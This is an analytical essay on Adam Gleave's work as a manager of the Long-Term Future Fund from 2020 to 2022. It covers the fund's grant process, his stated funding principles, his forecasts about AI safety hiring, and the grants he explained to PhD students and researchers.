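# Adam Gleave as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 to 2022, and what carried over to FAR.AI

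## How the fund worked and how Gleave joined it in 2020

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to people trying to reduce catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced artificial intelligence. It opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, was one of its five volunteer managers in 2020 and left at the start of 2022. He now runs FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that he co-founded. While he was at the fund, the managers published their reasons for most grants, usually under one manager's name, and answered donors' questions in public. These writings are a fairly detailed record of which AI safety work Gleave thought was worth funding, and why.

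AI safety research is work on getting AI systems to do what people actually want, including future systems far more capable than current ones. In its November 2020 round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical theory of how to align a human-level AI with human goals, and $44,668 to Lee Sharkey to look for ways of monitoring an artificial agent's internal processes while it runs. Much of the field is machine learning research, and Gleave once wrote in a forum comment that this part mostly requires the same skills as other machine learning research. He had noticed two differences. Safety researchers often have to turn a messy intuition into a formal problem before they can start, and they need to be their own harshest critics, a habit he found more common in computer security and mathematics than in machine learning. He thought both abilities were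 fairly easy to judge by reading a person's past work and talking to them, and the fund would soon ask him to do roughly that.

### The fund and its donors

The LTFF was part of EA Funds, which collects donations from people in and around effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited money and time. The fund was based on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its money went mostly to work on AI, with some for pandemics and forecasting. A few grants fell outside these areas, such as $50,000 to promote a different voting method in American elections.

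The fund was a small operation. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, who joined a few months after Gleave and later chaired the fund, counted 211 applications and 34 grants for 2020, worth about $1.3 million. Managers generally worked on it three to ten hours a week, alongside their main jobs. Over its lifetime the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds.

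Some of that money came from individuals giving online and some from institutions. In the *May 2021* report of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the managers mentioned an application for $1–1.5 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on the long-term future. The LTFF estimated in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, had historically supplied about 40% of its budget. This is slightly odd, since the usual case for the LTFF was that it paid for things Open Philanthropy didn't. It makes more sense as a division of labour, with a big funder backing a small one to read applications it had no time for.

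Oliver Habryka, a fellow manager who ran the discussion site LessWrong, made the case for small grants to individuals and new projects in a public question session in December (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). He said Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Ordinary donors were reluctant to fund individuals or new projects, partly because such gifts are usually not tax-deductible. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity from which EA Funds grew, had the legal set-up to make them deductible. He also thought the managers were better at judging people than organisations. He said their light process suited small grants but could not hold a million-dollar organisation to account, and that funding three organisations at $500,000 a year each would have used nearly the whole budget.

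The fund preferred to support individuals, but not strictly. In spring 2020 about half of the money went to three established organisations, but by November nearly all the grants went to individuals. Habryka said that much more would have gone to organisations without the other big funders, so the focus on individuals was a response to what others were leaving unfunded at the time.

Donors who answered a 2020 survey gave an average of 6.5 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the fund to a friend. Some had not expected so many AI grants, and some wanted "more legible" recipients, meaning reputable institutions whose merits an outsider could check.

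### From application to payout report

The fund ran three application rounds a year in 2020, and anybody could apply. The managers first rejected about 40% of applications as out of scope or clearly too weak. That figure comes from the sister Animal Welfare Fund, whose managers compared their own procedure with the LTFF's. Each remaining application went to one manager, who read it closely, often interviewed the applicant, sometimes read earlier work or called referees and outside experts, and then wrote a short summary and voted. Other managers could then add their own scores.

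Scores ran from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact and negative scores meant harm. Gleave gave the funding threshold as 2.5 in December 2020. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, writing for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, put it at 2.0 for the years before November 2022. Gleave was voting at the time, so his figure is probably more accurate for 2020, though the threshold may have changed afterwards.

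According to the 2023 account, a project's average score had to clear the threshold. Suppose five managers score a project 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 2.4 and the project fails, although two managers are very keen on it. A project with scores of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 averages 2.6 and passes, even if nobody is especially excited about it. Gleave wanted to review old grants on which the managers' scores had differed widely, to find out whether the fund should rely more on consensus or back anything that at least one manager was excited about.

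A manager with a conflict of interest stayed out of the discussion and the vote. The other managers' vote was only a recommendation. CEA then ran its own due diligence to make sure that each grant fitted its charitable purposes (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Grantees later had to submit progress reports on how they had spent the money.

The last step was the payout report, a public list of the round's grants with reasons written and signed by individual managers. These write-ups are the main evidence about Gleave's judgement, but each one he signed explains a decision the team made together. He was willing to argue for the grant in public, but he might not have made it alone, and his colleagues may have agreed for different reasons. Passages where he switches from "we" to "I" are better evidence of his own views. The reports list only grants, so they leave out any rejected applications he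 argued against.

### A doctoral student who used to be a trader

In early 2020 Gleave was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell supervised him at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research group. Before that he had run an effective altruism group at the University of Cambridge, interned at the AI company DeepMind, and worked as a quantitative trader so he could donate part of his pay.

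He had also already been a grantmaker, having won a donor lottery in 2017. Donors in the lottery pay into a pool, and each gets a chance, in proportion to their gift, of recommending where the entire pool goes (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017). *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) documents his decision, mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he chose still had funding gaps. He logged 45 hours, including talking with the organisations and writing.

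In the comments under the report, Gleave explained how he had split the money. All of it was unrestricted, because the recipients were small and he expected most of the benefit to come from their later growth. He had expected to give one organisation a larger share, but he gave something to every group that still looked promising after a close look, partly as payment for the time they had spent answering him. He also thought that much of the money his research moved would probably come from other readers of the report, and that his recommendations would be more credible if he put his own money behind them. He was explaining his grants in public to other donors, which is more or less what a payout report does.

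The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) tried Gleave out in its March 2020 round, and its *April 2020* report contains three write-ups under his name.

The largest of the three grants, $55,000, went to Dan Hendrycks, then a second-year PhD student at Berkeley, for a benchmark (a standard test) of how well language models predict human moral judgements. The money paid contractors to write and check question-and-answer pairs. Gleave liked benchmarks because they direct the attention of other researchers. He called the grant a "hits-based" bet because most benchmarks get little attention and a few become very influential. Hendrycks's earlier benchmarks made the bet more attractive. Gleave also noted that a model isn't necessarily safer because it can predict moral judgements in text, and that other researchers might wrongly conclude that teaching human values to machines was a solved problem.

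Michael Dickens received $33,000 for independent research, done on a grant outside any institution, into how altruists should invest and whether they should give now or later. Gleave's trading background helped him assess Dickens's earlier essays, which he judged to be straightforward but useful applications of asset pricing models. He disagreed with some of the claims, but noted that Dickens had marked them as controversial.

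The third grant was $10,000 to Vincent Luczkow, a master's student at the Montreal institute Mila who was about to start a PhD. Gleave supported it largely because Mila's stipends were low. They were equivalent to $18,000 to $21,500 a year, compared with at least $40,000 at a typical American university, and he had seen American students get less done because they were short of money. A grant could spare Luczkow from teaching for extra income. Gleave called the grant "slightly risky" because Luczkow had little track record, but his place at Mila and good references counted in his favour, and the possible loss was small.

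The Long-Term Future Fund announced the permanent appointments of Gleave and Bergal in its *September 2020* report, which has a payout date of 4 September. Matt Wage, the chair, appointed both after a search in which he consulted the existing managers and advisers. The fund was short of people who could evaluate AI safety work, since another manager, Alex Zhu, had left early in the year, and it expected more good applications in that area. The fund said it chose Gleave for his safety-relevant papers, his six years in effective altruism and his very positive references. It cited the donor lottery report as evidence of his "careful judgment" on longtermist questions, and said both recruits had engaged deeply with the applications during their trials. Gleave's profile on Manifund, a platform for grants, dates his service from February 2020 to January 2022, which includes the trial.

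### AI Impacts and the "fair share"

Gleave's first full round as a confirmed manager included a renewal for the independent researcher Joe Collman and $75,000 for AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies how and when advanced AI is likely to develop. In the Long-Term Future Fund's September report, Gleave wrote that AI Impacts' work had influenced his own outlook and that researchers he worked with often cited it in conversation. He mentioned its interviews on why AI might turn out well by default and its ongoing collection of historical cases in which technology advanced abruptly.

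He described much of this research as fairly obvious to look into, though nobody else had done it. He attributed this to academic incentives, because AI Impacts often summarised existing sources and crossed disciplines, and universities reward neither. Picking the right questions still took skill and a good knowledge of AI. He thought the answers could help funders decide which projects to support and when, and help researchers choose what to work on.

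The amount was about a fifth of AI Impacts' budget, which implies a budget of roughly $375,000. Gleave said that further donations would probably remain valuable, but the fund stopped there because of a rule of thumb. It often tried to pay established organisations a "fair share" of their budget, in line with the fund's own share of all the money available in the field. He said the rule makes it easier for donors to coordinate and pushes organisations to find several sources of income, so that losing one does less damage.

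The write-up does not mention a drawback of the rule. If the next dollar would do as much good as the last, holding back is right only when other donors provide the rest. Gleave also did not show how the fund arrived at a fifth. Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder, had far more to give and lists a general support grant of $50,000 to AI Impacts for 2020. The LTFF's "fair share" that year was 50% larger.

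### Conflicts of interest and an anonymous grantee

Bergal worked for AI Impacts as a contractor and took no part in that decision. Gleave likewise recused himself from the discussion and vote on another grant in the round, $75,000 for CHAI to hire a research engineer, because he was a graduate student there. The fund told donors about this in a note under the write-up.

Habryka wrote up the CHAI grant instead, and his support was lukewarm. He doubted research that stayed close to mainstream machine learning, and he attributed a large part of CHAI's impact to one person, Rohin Shah, who was about to leave. He gave himself around a 20% chance of changing his mind about similar grants in future, but added that colleagues who had also supported the grant were less doubtful. The recusal avoided a conflict of interest, but it also excluded the manager who knew CHAI best, which will happen often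 in a field this small. Donors had asked about conflicts in the survey, and EA Funds was drafting a policy with stricter rules for grants to managers' personal acquaintances. Jonas Vollmer, who had just become head of EA Funds, conceded in the December question session that the LTFF should have communicated better about conflicts, and recalled one past case that it may not have handled well.

All of this relies on donors knowing who got the money, but in November 2020 Gleave wrote up a grant whose recipient they did not know. The fund granted up to $40,000 to a PhD student in technical AI safety whose university salary was low enough to interfere with research. The student couldn't afford a new laptop, for example, and money worries raised the risk of burnout. Gleave had made the same argument for Luczkow in the spring. The student had a strong record in technical AI research and a clear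 interest in staying in safety. The student was also applying for money elsewhere and would return part of the grant if those applications succeeded.

The student also strongly preferred not to appear in a personalised public report. The managers had heard that their write-ups might be putting people off applying, and they already showed each one to the grantee before publication. They could also refer applicants to private donors who publish nothing. Instead, they made the fund's first anonymous grant, partly to let other applicants know that this was possible.

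Gleave acknowledged that anonymity makes it harder for donors to hold the fund to account. Without the student's name, donors can't look up the student's papers or find out whether the student shares an office or a flat with one of the managers. In place of the name, the Long-Term Future Fund assured donors that every manager had agreed to the grant, that none had a conflict of interest, and that an outsider had reviewed it. The reviewer, Rohin Shah, by then a well-known safety researcher, found the grant clearly above the bar. His main worry was that the student might leave safety work after graduating, which he considered a minor risk.

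Shah was a sensible choice, and naming him gave donors someone independent of the fund who could object if the account was wrong. But he was hardly independent of Gleave, since the two had been at CHAI together until that year. Gleave ended the write-up by asking readers whether the fund should make anonymous grants again and what other safeguards it could add. The fund went further toward anonymity after Bergal became chair in February 2021. She made public reporting optional for grantees, and some later grants were never made public. She defended the change by saying it brought in better applications, but accepted that outsiders learned less from the fund as a result.

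## The funding principles he set out in December 2020

From 4 to 7 December 2020, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund answered questions from donors and applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The thread grew to 153 comments, and Gleave wrote many of the longer answers. They are the best source for his general views because he had to explain his rules in them, whereas payout reports cover one grant at a time. He often added that an answer was only his own opinion, and his colleagues argued with him in the thread on several points.

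### Independent research as a bridge

One questioner worried that people would finish an LTFF grant, find no more money, and go back to safe jobs in universities or established organisations. Gleave was keener on those jobs than the questioner was. He thought it was hard for people to do great work alone, and he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit them before funding them to do so. He suspected that most independent researchers get less done than they would in an organisation, though he accepted that many can't join one because of where they live or because the organisations have no room.

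He had applied this standard to Joe Collman three months earlier. The fund had already given Collman $10,000 to work on debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In the Long-Term Future Fund's September report, Gleave said he set a "fairly high bar" for independent research, but Collman had made progress alone and had begun working with Beth Barnes at OpenAI. The fund gave him another $25,000. Gleave hoped that Collman would produce work he could show to employers or other funders.

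Gleave thought organisations were better than independent work, but he still saw reasons to fund the latter. One was that employers avoid risk. Firing people hurts morale, and internships take up supervisors' time, so employers often don't hire someone who might turn out either excellent or useless. A grant gives that person time to build a portfolio, which makes hiring them less risky for the next employer. If the work goes badly, the fund can decline to renew the grant. Gleave said that for this reason the fund set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants, where it was willing to back long shots.

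His other reason was that he thought most AI safety organisations could expand by only 10–30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly. A bigger pool of applicants would let them pick better people, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to more hires. Interest in the field had grown very rapidly over the previous decade, leaving many talented people without positions. Grants could keep them working, and perhaps founding organisations of their own, until the existing ones caught up. Gleave's median guess was that organisations would be growing faster than the supply of people within three to seven years, so he expected the share of the fund's grants that went to individuals to fall eventually.

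It helps to put numbers on this. Suppose the field has 100 research places today and 40 suitable newcomers arrive every year.

| Yearly growth | Places after 3 years | Places after 7 years | First year with more than 40 new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 133 | 195 | Year 16 |
| 20% | 173 | 358 | Year 5 |
| 30% | 220 | 627 | Year 3 |

Gleave's forecast of three to seven years is reasonable if growth is in the middle or upper part of his range, and far too optimistic if it is at the bottom. At 20% growth, about 53 people from the first four years in the example would still have no place when hiring overtook arrivals. The example also assumes that the number of newcomers stays flat. If it grows by 20% a year as well, organisations growing at 20% never catch up. Gleave gave no figure for newcomers, so nobody can derive his forecast from his growth rates.

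Ozzie Gooen, another forum member, objected that some organisations could grow much faster, especially if they relied on engineering or marketing. His example was an organisation that manages data on biological risks. Gleave agreed that growth rates vary, but he thought new research fields were particularly slow because people learn research through something like apprenticeship. Technology start-ups can grow quickly because they hire people who already know how to program. He doubted that better-organised mentoring could do more than double the growth rate. He thought the best way to absorb more junior people was for them to do a PhD on any AI topic where good supervision was available and move into safety afterwards. That might allow growth above 10–30%, but only after a delay of three to five years.

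### The case against him

Linda Linsefors, who was helping to build support for independent AI safety researchers, pointed out that there weren't enough jobs. Entry-level posts were so competitive that being rejected was only weak evidence that a person couldn't have done the job well. Asya Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed too. He often saw AI PhD programmes reject extremely talented people who he was sure would have had offers a few years earlier. But he took this as an argument for temporary funding. He did not want a large fraction of the field working independently for the long term, and if organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster.

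Gleave said he would think better of long-term independent research if the people doing it formed flourishing communities. Linsefors replied that the founders of the existing safety organisations were already a proof of concept, since they had no safety mentors and less support than independent researchers had in 2020. She described an organisation as "just a crystalized collaboration of previously independent researchers". She also doubted that organisations would keep up with the field, and worried that fierce competition for jobs would push people to optimise for their careers rather than the research.

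Her argument about founders is good evidence that some people can manage without a mentor, but much weaker evidence that the typical applicant can, because the founders we know about are the ones who succeeded. I think she made a better point in passing, that someone who studies AI safety in an ordinary PhD programme, with a supervisor who doesn't work on it, is more or less an independent researcher. Gleave's case is about mentoring and structure, and being employed somewhere doesn't guarantee either.

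Oliver Habryka was more worried about what organisations do to the research itself. In the Long-Term Future Fund's September report, he said he had doubts about CHAI's research because mainstream machine learning had left no room for what he considered the most valuable safety work. He had spoken several times to authors who had to cut their papers' most important contributions to AI alignment to get through peer review. Some had to add simulations with predictable results, which complicated the papers and distracted from the general argument. In December he added that research on the long-term future suits individuals with small grants, because many people should be exploring many directions and online forums let them contribute without an organisation.

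Gleave accepted that academic incentives can be bad, and had himself blamed them for the gap that AI Impacts filled. But he and the managers who disagreed with him were both relying on hunches about how independent and established researchers compare. He wanted to see more evidence, such as case studies of the most impressive breakthroughs, and said he would be more convinced if people who started with different views reached similar conclusions.

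A later dispute shows how hard this is to settle. In a report on the LTFF's grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues discussed $40,000 for Logan Smith to work on sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The AI company Anthropic published similar research at around the same time. Linch Zhang, the report's main author, counted both efforts among the year's most meaningful advances in AI safety. A senior researcher strongly objected that Anthropic's results were much more valuable because, unlike the independent results, they were solid enough for others to build on. Zhang said he lacked the expertise to decide. He also believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area, which is what Gleave's bridge was supposed to achieve.

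### Risk, and why most projects don't help

A prospective donor asked whether the fund would take more risks. Gleave considered it fairly close to risk-neutral already, meaning it would accept a small chance of a large benefit as readily as a safe bet with the same average value. He said the fund received about twice as many complaints about taking too many risks as about taking too few, but noted that the people who write in may not be typical donors.

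He made an exception for projects that could do serious harm, because he wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse". If several funders can each approve a project alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful projects go ahead too often. He estimated that this concern affected fewer than 10% of decisions, with a higher share in community building, biosecurity and policy. Bergal's examples of possible harm included careless lobbying that makes policymakers less willing to listen next time.

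Much of the apparent caution in Gleave's voting came from his belief that most projects would have no positive effect on the long-term future. He reasoned that otherwise somebody would already have dealt with the biggest risks. He therefore needed strong evidence before he expected much from a grant. Suppose a proposal's references and past work are five times as likely for a useful project as for a useless one. If a manager thinks one project in five is useful, this evidence raises the proposal's chance of being useful to 56%. If he thinks it is one in fifty, the same evidence raises the chance to only 9%. A manager who starts from one in fifty will turn down many of the same proposals as a risk-averse manager who starts from one in five, even if he doesn't mind risk.

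I'm not sure his reason for the low starting point is strong enough. The big risks could remain unsolved either because most projects fail or because very few people had tried, since the field was small in 2020. Gleave said he couldn't easily test the assumption because he would need to know how the rejected projects would have turned out. He knew of no rejected project that had done really well, but he hadn't checked systematically, and he would only hear about those that found funding elsewhere.

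Zhang, then a forum member who joined the fund about a year later, suspected that the managers were avoiding good grants that were hard to explain to donors. Gleave defended grants that outsiders can understand, arguing that they make the fund more accountable and that donors who know less than the managers will reasonably give less if they can't follow the reasoning. He said he voted on LTFF money much as he would spend his own, apart from being stricter about conflicts of interest, but admitted that his taste in grants was more conservative than that of some other longtermists. Habryka thought pressure towards low-risk grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value, and said this was one reason he had become less involved.

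Gleave wanted to review old grants that had divided the managers, as well as successes the fund hoped to repeat. To hold the managers to account, he also wanted to review grants that donors had criticised or that involved possible conflicts of interest. Many of the other grants were too small to justify a detailed review.

### Topping up a salary

When asked where he would like more applications, Gleave first named people who were already doing great work on poor pay. His rule was that if he would happily pay someone $Y a year to do the work independently, and their employer paid them $X, the fund should be happy to pay the difference, $Y−X, as long as the person had a good plan for the money. The plan could include a decent computer, a home office, cleaners, or enough savings to stop worrying. He knew productive people who lived on meal-replacement drinks and worked from their beds, but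 said he would quickly burn out if he tried it.

Under this rule, a researcher whose university pays her $25,000 and whose work Gleave would fund at $60,000 if she were independent could receive a top-up of $35,000. But she is already doing the research. If her work is worth $60,000 and the money helps her get 20% more done, the fund has paid $35,000 for an extra $12,000 of research. She would need to get about 58% more done for the fund to break even. If she is about to leave for a better-paid job, however, the whole $60,000 of research is at stake. The difference between Y and X is therefore better as a ceiling than as a target, and the condition about having a good plan matters more than the size of that difference.

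His other preferences also took into account what would happen without the fund. He liked funding researchers with a good record who worked on problems other funders might miss, including research distillation (explaining and organising existing results). He also liked grants that the fund was unusually well placed to judge, for example because a manager was an expert in the subject or because the application was urgent and a round was about to start. Other donors were less likely to make those grants, so the fund's money made more difference. He applied the same reasoning to donors, telling them to consider giving directly to a person the fund had rejected if they knew more about that person than the managers did.

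### Influence, recruitment and biosecurity

Gleave was wary of people and organisations that wanted influence but had no clear plan for using it to improve the long-term future. He said this came up surprisingly often, and that many think-tanks and academic centres do it by default. Non-profits often survive by trading in prestige, and it is easy to justify a compromise now by the good you will do later. He was torn, because people without power probably can't solve some big problems. But a donor who pays for influence today has little way of knowing whether the recipient will later use it for good. He made an exception for people he trusted to an unusually high degree.

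He had a similar worry about recruitment drives that bring in more people but lower the quality or diversity of the community. People tend to recruit others like themselves, so early members have a lasting effect. Gleave admitted that when he ran student groups, he used to assume bigger was always better. Habryka listed both concerns among his top five reasons for being unexcited about a grant.

Gleave said he was about as excited by an additional grant in biosecurity as by one in AI, largely because biosecurity seemed much more neglected among longtermists. But the fund made many more AI grants. He explained that it received more AI applications and accepted relatively few of the biosecurity ones, many of which proposed general awareness-raising without enough thought about who needed to hear what.

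### The faults he admitted

When asked about the fund's biggest mistake, Gleave named unclear messaging. Some donors had been surprised by its AI grants, and the survey had found many who were disappointed that it didn't fund work on climate change. The team had rewritten the fund's web page, and EA Funds had added a separate climate fund.

He also thought the managers had too little contact with grantees. He wanted them to give strategic advice to around 10% of applicants and hold them to account, especially organisations that would depend on the fund for much of their budget. In about a third of these cases, the fund had turned down an organisation because it disliked the organisation's current direction, even though a more hands-on donor might have found it a good opportunity.

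A donor writing as AnonymousEAForumAccount did not think the new page had fixed the messaging. The page's opening sentence named AI and pandemics as the fund's special concerns, but the plain statement that grants had prioritised AI, and would continue to do so in the short term, came about 1,500 words later. The donor found five past grants for pandemics, worth $114,000 in total. AI had received roughly 19 times as much. At Open Philanthropy, the ratio of AI to pandemic funding was about 1.5 to 1.

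Gleave replied that both sentences were accurate, because the opening one described the fund's aims and the later one described its recent grants. He said that if an amazing new biosecurity organisation applied, it might receive most of the next round's money, and a donor who had read only about past grants wouldn't expect that. He thought most newcomers were choosing between funds for entirely different causes and needed to know the aims first, but he offered to consider adding a breakdown of grants.

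I think the donor had the better argument. People usually want to know what their money will probably pay for, and past grants were the better guide. *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing team's 2026 announcement, describes the Long-Term Future Fund as having become mostly focused on AI risk in its last few years. Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, won't support biosecurity for now except where it overlaps with AI.

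### How his forecasts have turned out

Gleave's three-to-seven-year window runs from December 2023 to December 2027, so he could still be right, but organisations do not seem to have caught up yet. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, which draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, describes organisations short of senior researchers who can supervise juniors, so they hire very selectively and promising candidates can't get in. AI automation is making this worse by raising the standard for human hires, which nobody in the 2020 thread anticipated. A reader commenting on *New talent is coming to AI safety* described employers sorting through ever more applications, and applicants who might together spend thousands of hours on a single job opening.

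Gleave's diagnosis has therefore held up better than his timing, since mentoring is still the bottleneck. When EA Funds launched the new fund in 2026, it made the related argument that the field has many training programmes but too few organisations to employ the people they train. EA Funds had a reason to stress the shortage, because it was raising money to start new organisations, but the interviews also support its argument. Linsefors's doubt that organisations would keep pace also seems justified so far. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on conversations with more than ten hiring managers, found that people who could lead work independently were the hardest to hire. A period of independent research might help someone learn to do that, or it might leave them without the training they need.

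Gleave predicted how two growth rates would compare, and none of this evidence measures that. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field up to late April, found many gaps and sources that were often outdated or unreliable. Without yearly counts of suitable candidates and new posts, we can't yet say that he was wrong, and we may still be unable to tell at the end of 2027.

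Gleave expected individuals to receive a smaller share of grants, but this hadn't happened by March 2024. In September 2020, four of the twelve recipients were organisations or group programmes, and they received over half the money. The November round then went almost entirely to individuals. Of the more than one hundred grants that Zhang and colleagues listed for 2023–24, only about one in ten names an organisation as the recipient. Gleave had said "eventually" and tied the decline to organisations catching up, so the lack of a decline is at least consistent with their not having caught up. The fund has since closed, so his prediction can't be tested over a longer period. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, other funders have set up large programmes for people moving into AI safety, so there is little sign that this kind of grant is disappearing.

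Gleave made the last forecast in response to a question about how to spend a billion dollars. He was tempted to become a leading early investor in AI start-ups, because a board seat would give him some say over a company that might build transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. He was 85% confident that an industry lab would build it first, rather than academia. When Zhang asked about companies that did not yet exist or were still at a very early stage, Gleave gave them about a 40% chance, with another 40% for existing companies and 20% for everyone else, including universities and national laboratories. Those figures put industry at 80%, slightly below his earlier 85%. He lowered the chance of a new company to perhaps 20% if transformative AI came within 20 years.

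He gave no definition of transformative AI, so people can disagree about whether the forecast can be judged yet. He was clearly right to look to companies as the likely builders, since they develop the leading AI systems of 2026 and universities are far behind. We can't tell from a single outcome whether 85% was the right number, though it now looks too low if anything. The 20% for a new company within 20 years also looks low, since Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was founded in 2021, only months after he made the estimate.

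## The grants he explained in 2021: doctoral students, a new laboratory and independent researchers

In December 2020 Gleave advised junior people who wanted to work on AI safety to start with a PhD. Over the following year, more than half of the grant money described in his write-ups went to PhD students. He signed 18 write-ups between September 2020, when the fund confirmed him as a manager, and December 2021. The table groups them by recipient and shows the maximum award where the final sum could be lower.

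| Recipients | Write-ups | Maximum awards | Share | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 7 | $520,349 | 50% | Amon Elders, Chad DeChant, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Kai Sandbrink, three anonymous grants |
| University laboratory | 1 | $200,000 | 19% | David Krueger |
| Independent researchers | 4 | $134,125 | 13% | Joe Collman (twice), Adam Shimi, one anonymous grant |
| Organisations | 2 | $125,000 | 12% | AI Impacts, Center for Election Science |
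| Other research with academics | 4 | $54,320 | 5% | Nick Wilson, Benedikt Hoeltgen, Anson Ho, Brad Saad |
| Total | 18 | $1,033,794 | | |

Krueger wanted part of his grant for PhD students, so almost 70% of the total went to doctoral students or to a laboratory that trained them. This may reflect how the fund's managers divided the applications as much as Gleave's own preferences, since he was a PhD student in machine learning and an obvious choice to read applications from other PhD students.

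### The price of an hour

In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Gleave explained a grant of $41,869 to an anonymous student for the third and fourth years of a machine learning PhD. The student's stipend was about $21,000 a year, so the grant roughly doubled his income. The student expected to spend it on home office equipment, meal replacements, a cleaner and similar expenses.

Gleave guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would let a student in this position do 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week. Over a 50-week year, that is 100 to 400 hours, at $200 to $50 each. He would be very excited to buy an hour of the median junior safety researcher's time for $50, but was only weakly in favour at $100 and leaned against at $200. For the grant to be worthwhile, the student therefore has to gain at least about four hours a week, which brings the price down to $100 an hour. If every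 figure from two to eight is equally likely, the fund gets an average of 250 hours a year at $80 each.

He added that he could easily go four times higher or lower depending on the candidate. He might pay $400 for an hour of one student's time and hesitate to pay $25 for an hour of another's. This range is much wider than the estimate's $50 to $200, so the amount he would pay depended more on his opinion of the student than on the calculation.

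Even $80 an hour is expensive compared with some of the fund's other options. In the same round it paid Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research, or about $30 an hour if he worked 2,000 hours. Gleave thought it was worth paying slightly more for existing researchers. He preferred 10 researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research to 11 who each produce one. The total output is the same, but the larger group spends more time on communication, since 11 people form 55 possible pairs and 10 form 45. He also thought a field's reputation depends partly on its average researcher and affects who joins later. These reasons support a small premium, but $80 is more than two and a half times $30. His other argument better justifies the difference. A student's record during the PhD has a lasting effect on later jobs, especially faculty posts, so the extra hours may have benefits after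 the PhD.

The student had not yet done any work aimed directly at the long-term future. Gleave thought it reasonable for students to build skills first by following the research of the people around them, who can give the best feedback, provided they eventually move to more important work. He put the chance that this student would not make that move within three years at around 25%, and said he would regret the grant in that case. If the extra hours are worth nothing when the student stays away from safety work, the average price per useful hour rises from $80 to $107, so the decision was close by his own figures.

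A few months later the fund gave $85,530 to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, a PhD student at Cambridge, for the same purpose, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021*. Gleave referred readers to his earlier reasoning and added only that Krasheninnikov had already worked on important safety topics and that his supervisor, David Krueger, shared his interests. Gleave did not repeat the price calculation or say how many years the money would cover. At the $20,000 a year in his earlier example, it would last more than four years, which is long for a British PhD, so the yearly amount was probably higher. If so, Krasheninnikov would have needed to gain more hours for the fund to pay the same price per hour.

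### Students other funders could not pay

Gleave was often reluctant to pay for an entire PhD because of adverse selection. Governments, universities, private endowments and supervisors' grants all fund doctoral students, so the LTFF mostly hears from people whom those funders have rejected. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak candidates look for money, and other funders support 90 of the strong ones and 30 of the weak ones. If everyone else applies to the LTFF, it receives 10 strong applications and 70 weak ones, so strong candidates make up an eighth of its applicants, compared with half of the original pool.

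The largest grant in the table, $250,000, went to Amon Elders, to whom this filter mostly did not apply. Elders wanted to do a PhD with Michael Osborne, a machine learning professor, probably on how AI systems handle data unlike their training data. British universities had little funding for foreign students after Brexit, and Elders was ineligible for most of the usual sources, so his lack of funding from them was not evidence that he was a weak candidate. He received five offers, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge. Having funding helped him secure an offer, so the five offers are slightly weaker evidence of merit than they would otherwise be.

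How much difference the money made is less clear. Elders was eligible for some other funding, but the deadlines had passed and waiting would have delayed him by a year. If he would have won that funding the next year, the LTFF spent a quarter of a million dollars to start one PhD a year sooner. Gleave wrote in the same report that most of the fund's PhD grants had probably only brought forward a PhD that would have happened anyway. He didn't estimate Elders's chances of finding other money, which a donor would most want to know. He said he worried that Elders might choose topics irrelevant to the long-term future and then stay with them, since researchers tend to get hired for the kind of work they have already done.

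Chad DeChant was in the final year of a computer science PhD at Columbia University, working on AI agents that can accurately report their own actions in ordinary language. He had changed supervisors to pursue the topic, and his new supervisor had no grant to pay him from. The LTFF gave him $90,000 to finish. Gleave thought the research might help with safety, but he mainly wanted DeChant to be able to combine technical work with policy, where many jobs require a PhD. Gleave did not discuss how likely it was that the late change of supervisor and lack of funding were signs of a struggling student rather than bad luck.

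Gleave had less room to explain his grants by then. The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants worth $2.08 million in the second half of 2021, more than it had granted in the whole of 2020, and Bergal said the write-ups had become shorter because there were more grants and the managers had limited time. Gleave used around 900 words to explain a $200,000 grant in May and little more than 100 to explain DeChant's. The later write-ups mention fewer doubts, but they are too short to show whether he had fewer.

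Gleave needed less justification for small grants. Kai Sandbrink, a doctoral student at Oxford, received $4,950, although Gleave found the direct benefit of Sandbrink's research to AI safety "tenuous". Sandbrink had master's degrees in neural computation and China studies and hoped to spend part of his PhD in Beijing. Gleave thought closer contact between Chinese and Western researchers would help both sides share safety techniques and agree on standards.

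### Krueger's laboratory in Cambridge

The 900 words were about David Krueger, who had just joined the Cambridge faculty and applied for money to pay PhD students and buy computers. Gleave's own group, CHAI, was the only university group he knew of with enough people working on technical AI safety to sustain itself. He hoped that with more laboratories like Krueger's, students would no longer have to choose between a good programme and one where they could study safety.

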